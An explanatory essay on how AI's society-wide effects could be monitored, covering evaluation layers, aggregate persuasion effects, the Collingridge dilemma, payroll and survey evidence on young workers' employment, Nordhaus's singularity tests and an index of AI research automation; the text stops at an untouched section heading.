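# Monitoring AI's effects on society, and why companies may miss the largest ones

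## What does it mean to monitor AI's effects on society?

Monitoring AI's effects on society means measuring, repeatedly and in the same way, how AI changes employment, public opinion, institutions and the distribution of power. Most AI safety testing, by contrast, examines one product before release, usually for dangerous abilities such as help with building a weapon. Changes in the labour market or in public trust come from many people using many products, so testing a single product cannot reveal them. A change that shows only when many uses of AI are added up is a society-wide effect, which some authors call a "systemic impact" or "structural risk". Critics say the companies building the most capable models neglect these effects, although the same companies hold much of the data that could reveal them.

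### Measurement and monitoring

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) distinguish measurement from monitoring. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. It starts with deciding what one needs to know, then checking whether a tool exists to find it out. Monitoring is continuing that measurement over time so that meaningful changes stand out. Jess Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic, and they wrote the paper to persuade governments to build this capacity.

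Whittlestone and Clark's main example is face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from several companies, including IBM, and found that accuracy varied with a person's gender and skin type. IBM updated its system in response. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and also found large disparities. Both were audits, which measured the systems at one point in time. Vendors keep changing their products, so such results soon go out of date, and a single result doesn't show a trend. Whittlestone and Clark want continuous results, which governments could use much as they use inflation figures.

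However, even a continuous version of that test would track only products. Whittlestone and Clark concede that measures of a system's properties cannot show whether inaccurate systems lead to more wrongful arrests unless researchers also study how the system interacts with the society around it.

### Three layers, and one case followed through them

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), all from Google DeepMind, develop this distinction by sorting evaluations into three layers according to what the evaluator examines. Evaluations at the capability layer examine the AI system and its parts, including what the model can produce and what data it learned from. Those at the human interaction layer examine the people who use the system and what happens to them. Those at the systemic impact layer examine whatever surrounds both, such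 as an economy, a hospital, a school system or the natural environment. Each layer adds context that the previous one lacks, but researchers can work on all three at once. Most of the evaluations that the team found in 2023 belonged to the capability layer.

Misinformation shows how the layers can differ. A capability test measures how often a model produces falsehoods. One benchmark, TruthfulQA, measures how often a model gives false answers that it learned from human writing, and other methods compare a model's statements with Wikipedia. These scores measure harm imperfectly. A fabricated video of a cat scuba diving fools nobody, but a genuine photograph with the wrong caption can mislead many people.

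At the human interaction layer, researchers run experiments to see whether people believe the output and whether it influences them. Context begins to matter at this layer. For example, Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence that labelling some items as fake can make the unlabelled ones look more accurate. The choice of measure also matters. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the signing of a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but that their effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behaviour, so researchers who measured only attitudes would have misjudged what people went on to do.

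At the systemic level, researchers ask whether trust in the media falls and how much of what a population reads is synthetic and false. Weidinger and colleagues argue that researchers can anticipate such harms before release but can measure them only afterwards, because the harms take time and wide use to appear. Measuring them also requires different tools, such as population-wide surveys of trust or nationally representative records of what people watch and read.

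Even if a model scored perfectly on factual accuracy, trust could still fall. People who know that convincing fakes exist can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. A propagandist can build a misleading article out of true statements. The public also reads the output of other companies' models, which have worse scores. A capability test measures only one of the many factors that affect the systemic outcome.

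A worrying capability result also can't establish how AI is affecting society. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that in experiments AI-generated content changes beliefs at least as effectively as non-expert humans do. Yet they find limited systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread outside the laboratory. They cite an estimate that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated, though this leaves out content that nobody flagged or recognised as synthetic. One explanation they offer for the difference between the experiments and the field data is that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

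### Effects that appear only in the sum

Researchers cannot simply study individual users carefully and work upwards, because an effect too small to notice in one conversation can be large across a population. Suppose an AI assistant has 500 million users, and in one year a fifth of them, 100 million people, ask it about a contested policy. Its answers lean very slightly to one side, which raises support for the policy among those who asked by half a percentage point. That means 500,000 people have changed sides, or one in every 200 who asked, and none of the 200 would notice anything odd in the conversation.

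Now let a careful research team look for the effect in an experiment, with one group that talks to the assistant about the policy and one that does not. If about half of people support the policy to begin with, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula gives the size of each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.005² ≈ 157,000

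The largest persuasion experiment that Bengio and colleagues tabulate had 76,977 participants. A well-run study of ordinary size would most likely report no detectable effect. The company that runs the assistant is almost the only organisation that could easily recruit 314,000 participants.

The half a million people in this calculation might not stay persuaded. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments with adults in the UK, found conversation with AI 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static AI-written message, depending on the model. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. Nobody has shown that a tiny effect fades at the same rate as a large one, but if it does, about 200,000 of the 500,000 would still be persuaded after a month without further conversations to renew the effect.

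*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than the expert humans it was tested against, but in paid studies where the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The paper points out that nobody can add up effects per conversation to get a net effect on society without knowing what the conversations displaced. If the users would otherwise have read a newspaper with the same leaning, the net effect is nil. If they would have read a dozen newspapers with different leanings, the net effect may be larger than it looks, because a single model's leaning has replaced several that would have partly cancelled out.

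Some effects of AI appear only across society, so they can't be estimated by multiplying an effect on individuals. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of writing and research becoming more alike when many people rely on the same few systems. Each text may be good, and the loss of variety shows only when the texts are compared. They also warn that a small trial can find a benefit that disappears once everyone adopts the tool. For example, a firm that writes better advertisements with AI gains customers from its rivals until they do the same. Bengio and colleagues say that other possible effects, such as people gradually losing the ability to decide for themselves, remain highly speculative, and that methods for detecting them in aggregate are lacking.

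### Neighbouring activities

Companies and governments already run several kinds of checks that people easily mistake for monitoring of this sort.

Testing before release is the most familiar method. It is a weak guide to effects on society, partly because it happens too early and partly because test conditions differ from use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on a decade of community-led audits, says that "a system is not yet an impact". It would start with what happened to the people whom a system scored, flagged or advised. It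 also warns that when official registers leave out a whole population, as they did with migrant children in one of its cases, any evaluation built on those registers will leave it out too.

Abuse detection comes closer, because a company does it continuously and with records of real use. But the company is looking for people who break its rules, such as fraudsters, hackers and operators of propaganda accounts. In the invented case above, the users asked ordinary questions and the assistant answered them. Nobody broke a rule, so even a perfect abuse detector would have found nothing.

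Incident reporting collects cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, often in a public database. It suits distinct events, such as the one in May 2023 when an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon led several news outlets to report a real one, and US share prices briefly dipped. It is poorly suited to a slow decline in trust, which has no specific date, cause or visible consequence, and which no particular person is in a position to report. A count of reports also does not give a rate, because it leaves out the uses in which nothing went wrong. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling many individuals' reports to reveal patterns that no single reporter could see. This would bring incident reporting closer to monitoring, but it would still depend on each person noticing something worth reporting.

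### AGI and effects on its scale

The largest effects under discussion are those of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels in 2023, ranging from the ability of an unskilled person to performance better than every skilled human. Other definitions are economic, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in the world economy. METR uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that take months.

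The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. A model might do most office work in tests but have little effect on the economy because firms are slow to adopt it. A company might earn $100 billion from a product that leaves most occupations unchanged. For monitoring, it is more useful to define the effect than the system. An AGI-level impact is a society-wide effect of the size one would expect if AI could do most cognitive work, such as a break in the rate of economic growth or a large fall in the share of national income that goes to workers. Statisticians can look for either without deciding whether any system is AGI. People still disagree about how large an effect to expect. METR notes that AGI may or may not depress wages or cause mass unemployment, depending on how fast firms adopt it, how fast capabilities advance and what regulators allow.

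Effects of this size would be harder to monitor than smaller ones, partly because they could grow quickly. According to Bengio and colleagues, the weekly users of OpenAI's ChatGPT rose from 200 million to 700 million in about a year. An annual survey would have recorded only the start and end of that rise. In the invented case, the same growth would have multiplied the number of people who changed sides by three and a half. Tests of the model would not have detected the increase, because the model would not have changed. Monitoring would also be harder because once nearly everyone uses AI, few people or firms remain unaffected to serve as a comparison.

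Delay also does more harm in systems where effects set off further effects. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in such systems, an early intervention based on little information might prevent a harm that a later, better-informed one can no longer stop. Manual checks may also fail to keep up when a problem spreads across very many users and institutions, so some oversight may have to be automated, which brings its own risks.

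### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the trade-off between acting early and knowing enough in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive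 data may leave society exposed.

Monitoring can help with the knowledge half of the dilemma by shortening the time between the start of an effect and its detection. The delay may still be too long. Weidinger and colleagues observe that assessments made after the fact come too late to guide a system's development, and perhaps too late to avoid dependence on a harmful technology. This explains the interest in leading indicators, which are quantities that change before the effect they are used to predict.

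The other half of Collingridge's dilemma concerns the power to change course, which better data do not supply. He did not think the dilemma insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also notes. But Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often reduce his answer to monitoring and a continual search for error. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance tolerates mistakes, and managing how deeply any one of them becomes entrenched. If every department of a government depended on a single AI supplier, the government could have excellent statistics, watch a problem grow, and still find it very expensive to act.

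## What has to be measured, and how can an effect be traced to AI?

To give the earlier warning that Collingridge's dilemma calls for, a monitoring system has to start with a question narrow enough for data to answer. "Is AI harming workers?" is too broad, but "Are US employers hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI can partly do?" specifies the people, the outcome and the suspected cause.

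### The parts of a monitoring system

Once the question is set, the next step is to choose an indicator, an observable quantity that stands in for the effect. Here it might be the number of people aged 22 to 25 on company payrolls in each occupation. An indicator is narrower than the effect it stands in for. Payroll counts leave out the self-employed, for example, so a graduate who starts her own business looks the same as one who can't find work.

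The baseline is the indicator's level before AI could have affected it. Measuring it takes several years of data, because a single year may have been unusual and can't show whether the indicator was already rising or falling.

Even with a good baseline, a change since 2022 could come from interest rates or the end of the pandemic. Analysts therefore need a comparison group of people who lived through the same economy but whose work AI can do little of. They can use the change in that group's employment to estimate how everyone else's would have changed without AI. Attribution, or establishing how much of a change AI caused, depends mostly on the quality of this comparison.

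How often to measure depends on how fast the effect could grow and how noisy the indicator is. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates a public dashboard on young workers' employment every month. But monthly figures can mislead unless analysts account for seasonal patterns. For example, graduate unemployment rises every summer, when a new class starts looking for work.

A threshold for concern is the level at which someone has to act. Officials should set it in advance, because once a bad figure arrives, people who don't want to act can find a reason to wait for the next one. In recession policy, for example, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that the US government should automatically send households money once the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous twelve months. Her proposal also included a named body that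 must respond and has the money and legal power to do so. A monitoring system needs one too, because publishing figures doesn't oblige anyone to act.

### Indicators for four kinds of effect

Work is the easiest area to measure because employers already keep records. Headcount by age and occupation is a good indicator, but it cannot show whether a fall came from fewer hires or more departures unless the records follow individuals. Pay is another indicator, but average pay goes up when firms stop hiring beginners, even if nobody gets a raise.

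Statisticians can track the concentration of wealth by measuring the share that the richest 1% own. These figures usually arrive a year or more late and are unreliable for stakes in private companies, which matters if much of the new wealth is in unlisted AI companies. Power is harder to measure. One possible indicator is the share of a government's AI services that comes from its largest supplier. But it counts three suppliers as separate even if they all rent computers from the same cloud company, where one failure or one threat could stop them all. Neither indicator measures influence that involves no purchase, such as a company's ability to shape a law.

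Pollsters can follow public opinion by asking the same question in the same words for years, but typical polls are too imprecise to detect small changes. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and the difference between two such polls has one of more than 4. In the invented case of the assistant with 500 million users, support for the policy moved by half a point among those who asked. Pollsters could also track how much answers vary, since people who consult the same few models might come to agree more without any change in the average view. An election or a war can also bring opinions together, so this indicator needs a comparison group too.

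AI companies can count conversations, but this measures use rather than reliance, since a heavy user may simply find the tool convenient. A better indicator of reliance is how well people do a task without the tool, compared with how well they did it before they had it. Such tests are expensive, and volunteers may differ from everyone else. A lower score may also not indicate harm, because people may have lost a skill that nobody needs any more. Researchers can also record how often people accept an AI's advice unchanged. High acceptance could mean that users are careless or that the advice is good, and researchers can tell which only by planting errors and seeing who catches them.

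### How an exposure measure works

To find out whether AI has affected some jobs more than others, researchers first need to rank jobs by how much AI could do in them. They usually start from O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. Human raters or a language model then judge each task. In a widely used scheme that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, a task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. A task counts half as much if the model would need extra software built around it to save that much time. The occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three fully exposed and four half exposed, scores (3 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5.

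A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the jobs will disappear. Employers may not adopt the tool, and if they do, the work becomes cheaper and customers may want more of it. Suppose AI lets each bookkeeper serve 25% more clients. If lower prices bring in 25% more clients, employment stays the same, and if they bring in 40% more, it rises by 12%. Wages may rise if the tool takes over the simple tasks and leaves the expert ones, or fall if it takes over the expert tasks.

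The scores also go out of date. The economist Jed Kolko notes in a Good Morning America report that the jobs thought to be at risk will change as the technology changes.

Some researchers use records of what people do with AI instead of ratings of what it could do. Anthropic publishes the share of conversations with its model Claude that relate to each O*NET task, and classifies the conversations by whether the person hands the task over or works on it with Claude. This distinction matters because a single exposure score does not separate uses that may replace workers from uses that may make them more valuable.

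### What the payroll records show

The best-known use of exposure scores is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms with more than 26 million workers in total. Their main sample contains only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure and follow employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

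Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed. If the most exposed groups had grown at the same rate as the least exposed, every 100 jobs in them would have become about 110. They became about 89 instead, which is about 19% lower and matches the gap in the paper's August 2026 update.

The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline. That figure isn't directly comparable with the latest one, because it came from a statistical model that removes shocks common to everyone in a firm, such as a bad year for sales. On the simpler measure that the economists now use, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by 4 percentage points over the next eleven months.

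In a second comparison, employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, whereas a general downturn in those occupations should have hurt experienced workers too. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find the decline in occupations where Claude users mostly hand tasks over to the model. For the youngest workers, employment fell by roughly an extra 10% for each standard deviation increase in this kind of use, and the effect shrank with age. They find no such decline in occupations where people mostly work alongside the model, although this is less clear in Anthropic's later data. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, against 6% for the whole sample,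 so the payroll records show no general loss of jobs.

The economists call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their most serious reason for caution is that exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, while no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. In their regressions, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the figure to 9 points. The adjustment is right if it removes the effect of something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. But if AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

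The size of the measured decline also depends on the baseline. During the pandemic boom, employment in exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, and it has since fallen by about 30. Measured from November 2022, the fall is 17 or 18 points, because by then the boom had unwound and relative employment was roughly back to its pre-pandemic level. The later baseline is more defensible, since a boom that had already ended can't explain another three years of decline, but causes other than AI are still possible.

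Large firms and exposed occupations make up a larger share of ADP's sample than of the US economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in the payroll sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, it was only about 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference between the two sources. The 19% is therefore a better guide to white-collar work at established firms than to the whole US labour market.

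The 19% gap may also overstate job losses because people pushed out of exposed jobs can move into the comparison group, which then no longer shows what would have happened without AI. For example, 100 young people might work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If AI led employers to hire ten fewer programmers, and those ten people became teachers instead, the groups would have 90 and 110 members. Ninety is 18% below 110, so the gap would be nearly as large as the observed one even though everyone had work. In the payroll sample, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2% over the period. The people who would have been programmers may still have lost something, such as higher pay or the career they trained for, but that is a different harm from unemployment.

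### Remote work as a rival explanation

Most jobs that people can do from home involve a computer, and computer work is also where language models are useful. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) measures both an occupation's suitability for remote work and its exposure to AI, and the two have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A study that looks only at AI exposure could therefore mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

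Remote work could plausibly make employers less willing to hire beginners. A new graduate needs supervision and learns by watching colleagues, and both are harder over video calls. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback on their code, with the largest benefits for young and new staff. If beginners learn more slowly, a firm has less reason to invest in them.

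Lambert and Schindler test the idea on 243 million new hires, mostly reconstructed from online career histories, and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compare how the share of junior hires changed in more and less exposed occupations. Taken alone, AI exposure predicts that by 2025 the junior share fell about 5 percentage points more in an occupation two standard deviations more exposed than another. Remote work, taken alone, predicts a fall of similar size. When one model includes both, it can separate their effects only by using occupations where the two differ. The estimated effect of remote work then persists, while that of AI shrinks sharply, often to a level indistinguishable from zero.

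This kind of comparison tends to favor the factor that is measured better. If AI exposure scores are noisier than remote-work scores, the model will attribute some of AI's effect to remote work. Lambert and Schindler simulated the problem and concluded that the noise would have to be implausibly large. However, their simulation covers only random errors. Ratings made for an older AI model could be systematically wrong, for example by underrating the exposure of every job that newer systems have learned to do.

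The timing of the decline counts against AI as the only cause. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, also finds that youth unemployment began rising before AI spread widely. On pay, the economist Joshua Mask finds that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than those in other occupations, but he finds no consistent negative effect of AI exposure (Temple University, 2026).

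Brynjolfsson and colleagues have replied with their own data. Adjusting for remote work reduces their main estimate only from about 18 points to 15. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could in the payroll records and found that AI exposure still predicted a falling share of junior hires. So the disagreement seems to come more from the data than from the statistics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls of mostly large US firms and define junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler use online profiles from four countries and define them by the seniority of the role. Neither source covers everyone, and nobody has yet shown which is more accurate.

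### Graduates who are looking for work

If AI were keeping young people from finding any work, unemployment among recent graduates should rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, and compared June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. Unemployment in this group is nearly 2 percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so a comparison with spring would have made a normal seasonal rise look like an effect of AI.

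Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) reports no spike in unemployment among young US graduates. The rate was 7.3%, within the range of earlier summers, which ran from 6.3% in 2022 to 7.8% in 2024. It also did not rise significantly compared with the rates for graduates aged 30 to 49 or young people without degrees. Whether graduate unemployment appears to have risen or fallen depends on the base year, since the rate is one point higher than in 2022 and half a point lower than in 2024.

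EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* stresses a well-known weakness of the official unemployment rate, which is that it leaves out people who are not looking for work, including graduates who have given up. Fairlie and Wu therefore also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but were not searching. This raised the rate by nearly 2 points, but the broader measure showed no significant rise in 2026 either. They did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

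These results contradict the Stanford study less than headlines suggest. Fairlie and Wu measure whether graduates have any job, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count jobs in particular occupations. A would-be programmer who becomes a teacher widens the gap the Stanford study measures but doesn't change the unemployment rate. According to Infobae, Fairlie and Wu's own explanation is that payroll data track how many jobs exist in a field, whereas the unemployment rate also depends on how many people want them. All three findings could be true. Large firms may be hiring fewer beginners for work exposed to AI, partly because of remote work, while most of those beginners find other jobs.

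Fairlie and Wu warn that 2026 may be the first year in which AI use at work was widespread enough to detect, and that later graduates could fare worse. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports the study's finding that median monthly spending on AI per employee has doubled since the end of 2025. An early finding of no effect is therefore weak evidence about the next few years.

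### Why a survey can miss a large change

The CPS represents the whole population, which payroll records do not. Its weakness is that it contains few people in any one occupation, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a survey covers 60,000 workers, of whom 0.5%, or 300, are in one occupation. Employment in that occupation then falls by 10%, and a new survey of the same size finds 270. To judge the difference of 30, an analyst compares it with the standard error, which is the typical size of the differences that chance alone would produce:

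standard error ≈ √(300 + 270) ≈ 24

30 / 24 ≈ 1.3

By convention, analysts treat a difference as real only if it is at least about twice the standard error, because chance rarely produces one that large. The loss of a tenth of an occupation is only 1.3 times the standard error, so they can't distinguish it from chance variation in who answered the survey. The count would have to drop by 47, or about 16%, to reach the threshold. A true fall of 16% would reach it only about half the time, since chance can also make the drop look smaller than it is. The true fall would have to be about 22% to have an 80% chance of being detected.

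If 8% of the people in the occupation are aged 22 to 25, the survey contains 24 of these young workers. That number would have to fall by 12 before the change passed the test, so the survey could only just detect half of the occupation's young workers losing their jobs.

The calculation assumes that both surveys draw people at random and independently, that everyone answers, and that interviewers record each occupation correctly. Real surveys sample people in clusters and have to correct for those who refuse, which usually makes the errors larger. However, the CPS interviews many of the same households again, which makes month-to-month changes somewhat easier to detect. The calculation also applies to a single occupation picked in advance. An analyst who checked 400 occupations in which nothing had changed would expect about 20 apparently significant changes, roughly half of them declines.

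By pooling twelve independent surveys from before the change and twelve from after it, the analyst could detect a fall of about 5% in the occupation, but would have to wait a year for the answer. Combining occupations into a few large groups avoids the wait but mixes jobs that AI affects with jobs that it does not. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis in the CPS, the data were too noisy to confirm or refute the payroll results.

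A payroll sample of 4 million would include 1,600 young workers in the same occupation, enough to detect a fall of about 7% by the same formula. However, a bigger sample reduces only random error. If young programmers are moving from large firms to start-ups that ADP doesn't serve, adding more ADP records would still miss their new jobs.

### What data would settle the question

The cause matters because the remedies differ. Lambert and Schindler see their result as a reason for optimism, since firms can learn to supervise and train beginners remotely. They think a decline caused mainly by AI would call for more drastic policy. Some help, such as a subsidy for hiring young people, might make sense in either case and need not wait until the cause is known.

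Some occupations help separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists have relatively high AI exposure but can't easily work from home. Family therapists and sales managers can work remotely but have relatively low exposure. Young people's employment should fall in the first group if AI is the cause, and in the second if remote work is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that among jobs people can't do remotely, employment grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, which favours the AI explanation. But there are few such occupations, and other changes were affecting some of them. Online banking, for example, was reducing the need for tellers long before 2022.

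Later data will also help separate the two explanations. If remote work has stabilized while AI use keeps growing, an effect of remote work should level off and an effect of AI should keep growing. The widening of the gap from 15% to 19% fits AI better, but a gap in the number of people employed can keep widening for years after a single drop in hiring, as each small new cohort replaces a larger one.

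Records of which firms adopted AI, and when, would provide a more direct test. The payroll sample can't supply them, because ADP removes the firms' identities and the economists can't link the sample to other data. Even with such a link, a simple comparison of adopters with other firms could mislead. Infobae quotes the economist Anders Humlum as saying that the firms that spend the most on AI subscriptions also hire the most. AI may be helping them grow, or growing firms may have more money for both staff and software. A firm that gave an AI tool to some of its offices at random, and to the rest a year later, would produce better evidence about its own hiring, but not about what happens to the people it turns away.

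Those people are easier to follow if researchers classify them by something AI can't have changed. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) calculates exposure for each college major from the jobs its graduates typically took before AI spread. A computer science graduate who becomes a teacher still counts as exposed, so her move can't inflate the comparison group as the programmers' moves did in the earlier example.

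According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the ideal source would be frequent records of every worker in the country, with age and occupation. To separate AI's effects from those of remote work, it would also need dated information on each employer's use of both. The Census Bureau already surveys firms about AI, but existing government employment data either lack the necessary detail on workers or cover too few of them. Danish data come closer to the ideal. In a 2025 study cited by Lambert and Schindler, Humlum and Vestergaard linked representative surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Their data end well before 2026, which Fairlie and Wu think may be the first year an effect on graduates could show.

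## Which signs would show effects on the scale of AGI?

Payroll records can show that firms are hiring fewer young programmers, but an ordinary new technology could also cause that. An AGI-level impact would show in the figures for a whole economy. Statisticians already publish those figures, and an economist has worked out how they should change if such an impact were coming.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

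In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs that growth was about to rise sharply because computers and software were taking over more of the economy's work. Whether that can happen depends on how easily computers replace people, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. As computing gets cheaper, firms spend a larger share of their budgets on it if the elasticity is above 1, but a smaller share if it is below 1, in which case the work that still needs people limits growth.

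*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a typical simulation from Nordhaus's paper. The number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. In a standard model of this kind, the split of income follows a simple rule:

capital's share / labour's share = constant × (effective capital per worker)^0.2

The exponent is (1.25 − 1) / 1.25, so if effective capital per worker grows by 10% a year, the ratio on the left grows by only about 2% a year. If capital starts with a third of all income, it would take roughly 150 years to reach 90%. Output growth is about 10% multiplied by capital's share, so it would rise from 3.3% to 9% a year over the same period. New investment, which this calculation leaves out, would shorten that time. Growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation stays constant, because the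 fast-improving part of the economy becomes a larger share of it.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from his model and compared them with the data.

| Quantity | What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | It speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income | It rises towards 100% | It was rising, but would need about a century |
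| Price of capital goods | It falls faster and faster | It was falling only slowly outside computing |
| Capital stock relative to output | It rises | It was falling slightly |
| Information technology's share of capital | It rises towards 100% | It was rising, but would need more than a century |
| Wage growth | It speeds up | It was slowing |

He concluded that a singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this to mean not before 2100. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, the best estimates for four of the six quantities had the opposite sign from the prediction, and only the two shares were moving in the predicted direction.

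A forum commenter accepted the results as evidence against a singularity soon, and said that, going only by economic arguments of this kind, they would put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%. They doubted some details of the model, such as the very high share of information capital, but didn't think these changed the conclusion.

A bigger limitation now is that Nordhaus published before ChatGPT existed, so we can't learn much from his verdicts about the systems that came after it. More recent evidence on productivity is similar, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which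 is far from a break in the trend.

The wage test is the least reliable of the six for AGI. In Nordhaus's model, people remain useful, so better machines make each worker more productive and pay rises faster even as labour's share of income shrinks. But if AI could do nearly all cognitive work, employers might not need the workers. METR says a crucial question is whether demand for human labour can survive an abundant supply of AGI "workers". Slowing wages could therefore mean that no singularity is coming, or that one is coming in a form Nordhaus didn't model. Capital's share is easier to interpret, but it can also rise because landlords or monopolists are earning more.

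### The automation of AI research as an earlier sign

Nordhaus's six quantities all describe the whole economy, so they can move only after many firms have changed how they work. But AI companies can use a new model in their own research the day it is ready. If AI speeds up AI research, the evidence should therefore appear inside those companies first, so the automation of AI research may be a leading indicator.

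Anthropic published a measure of this kind in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index measures how far its model Claude has automated the company's research and development, and the headline figure is the share of the work that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If a newer model gives higher ratings than an older one would, the index could rise without any change in the work.

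Over the same period Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why. Suppose that 26% of the work takes no time at all once Claude leads it, and that the other 74% takes as long as before. Then the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half of the work. This is a simplification, since the index may not measure shares of time and Claude also helps with work that people lead. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the same problem at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code.

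The formula also shows that equal rises in such an index don't produce equal gains in speed. A rise from 20% to 25% increases the maximum speed-up from 1.25 to 1.33 times, while a rise from 90% to 95% increases it from 10 to 20 times. An observer waiting for a large jump in the index could miss the few points that matter most.

### Could the feedback sustain itself?

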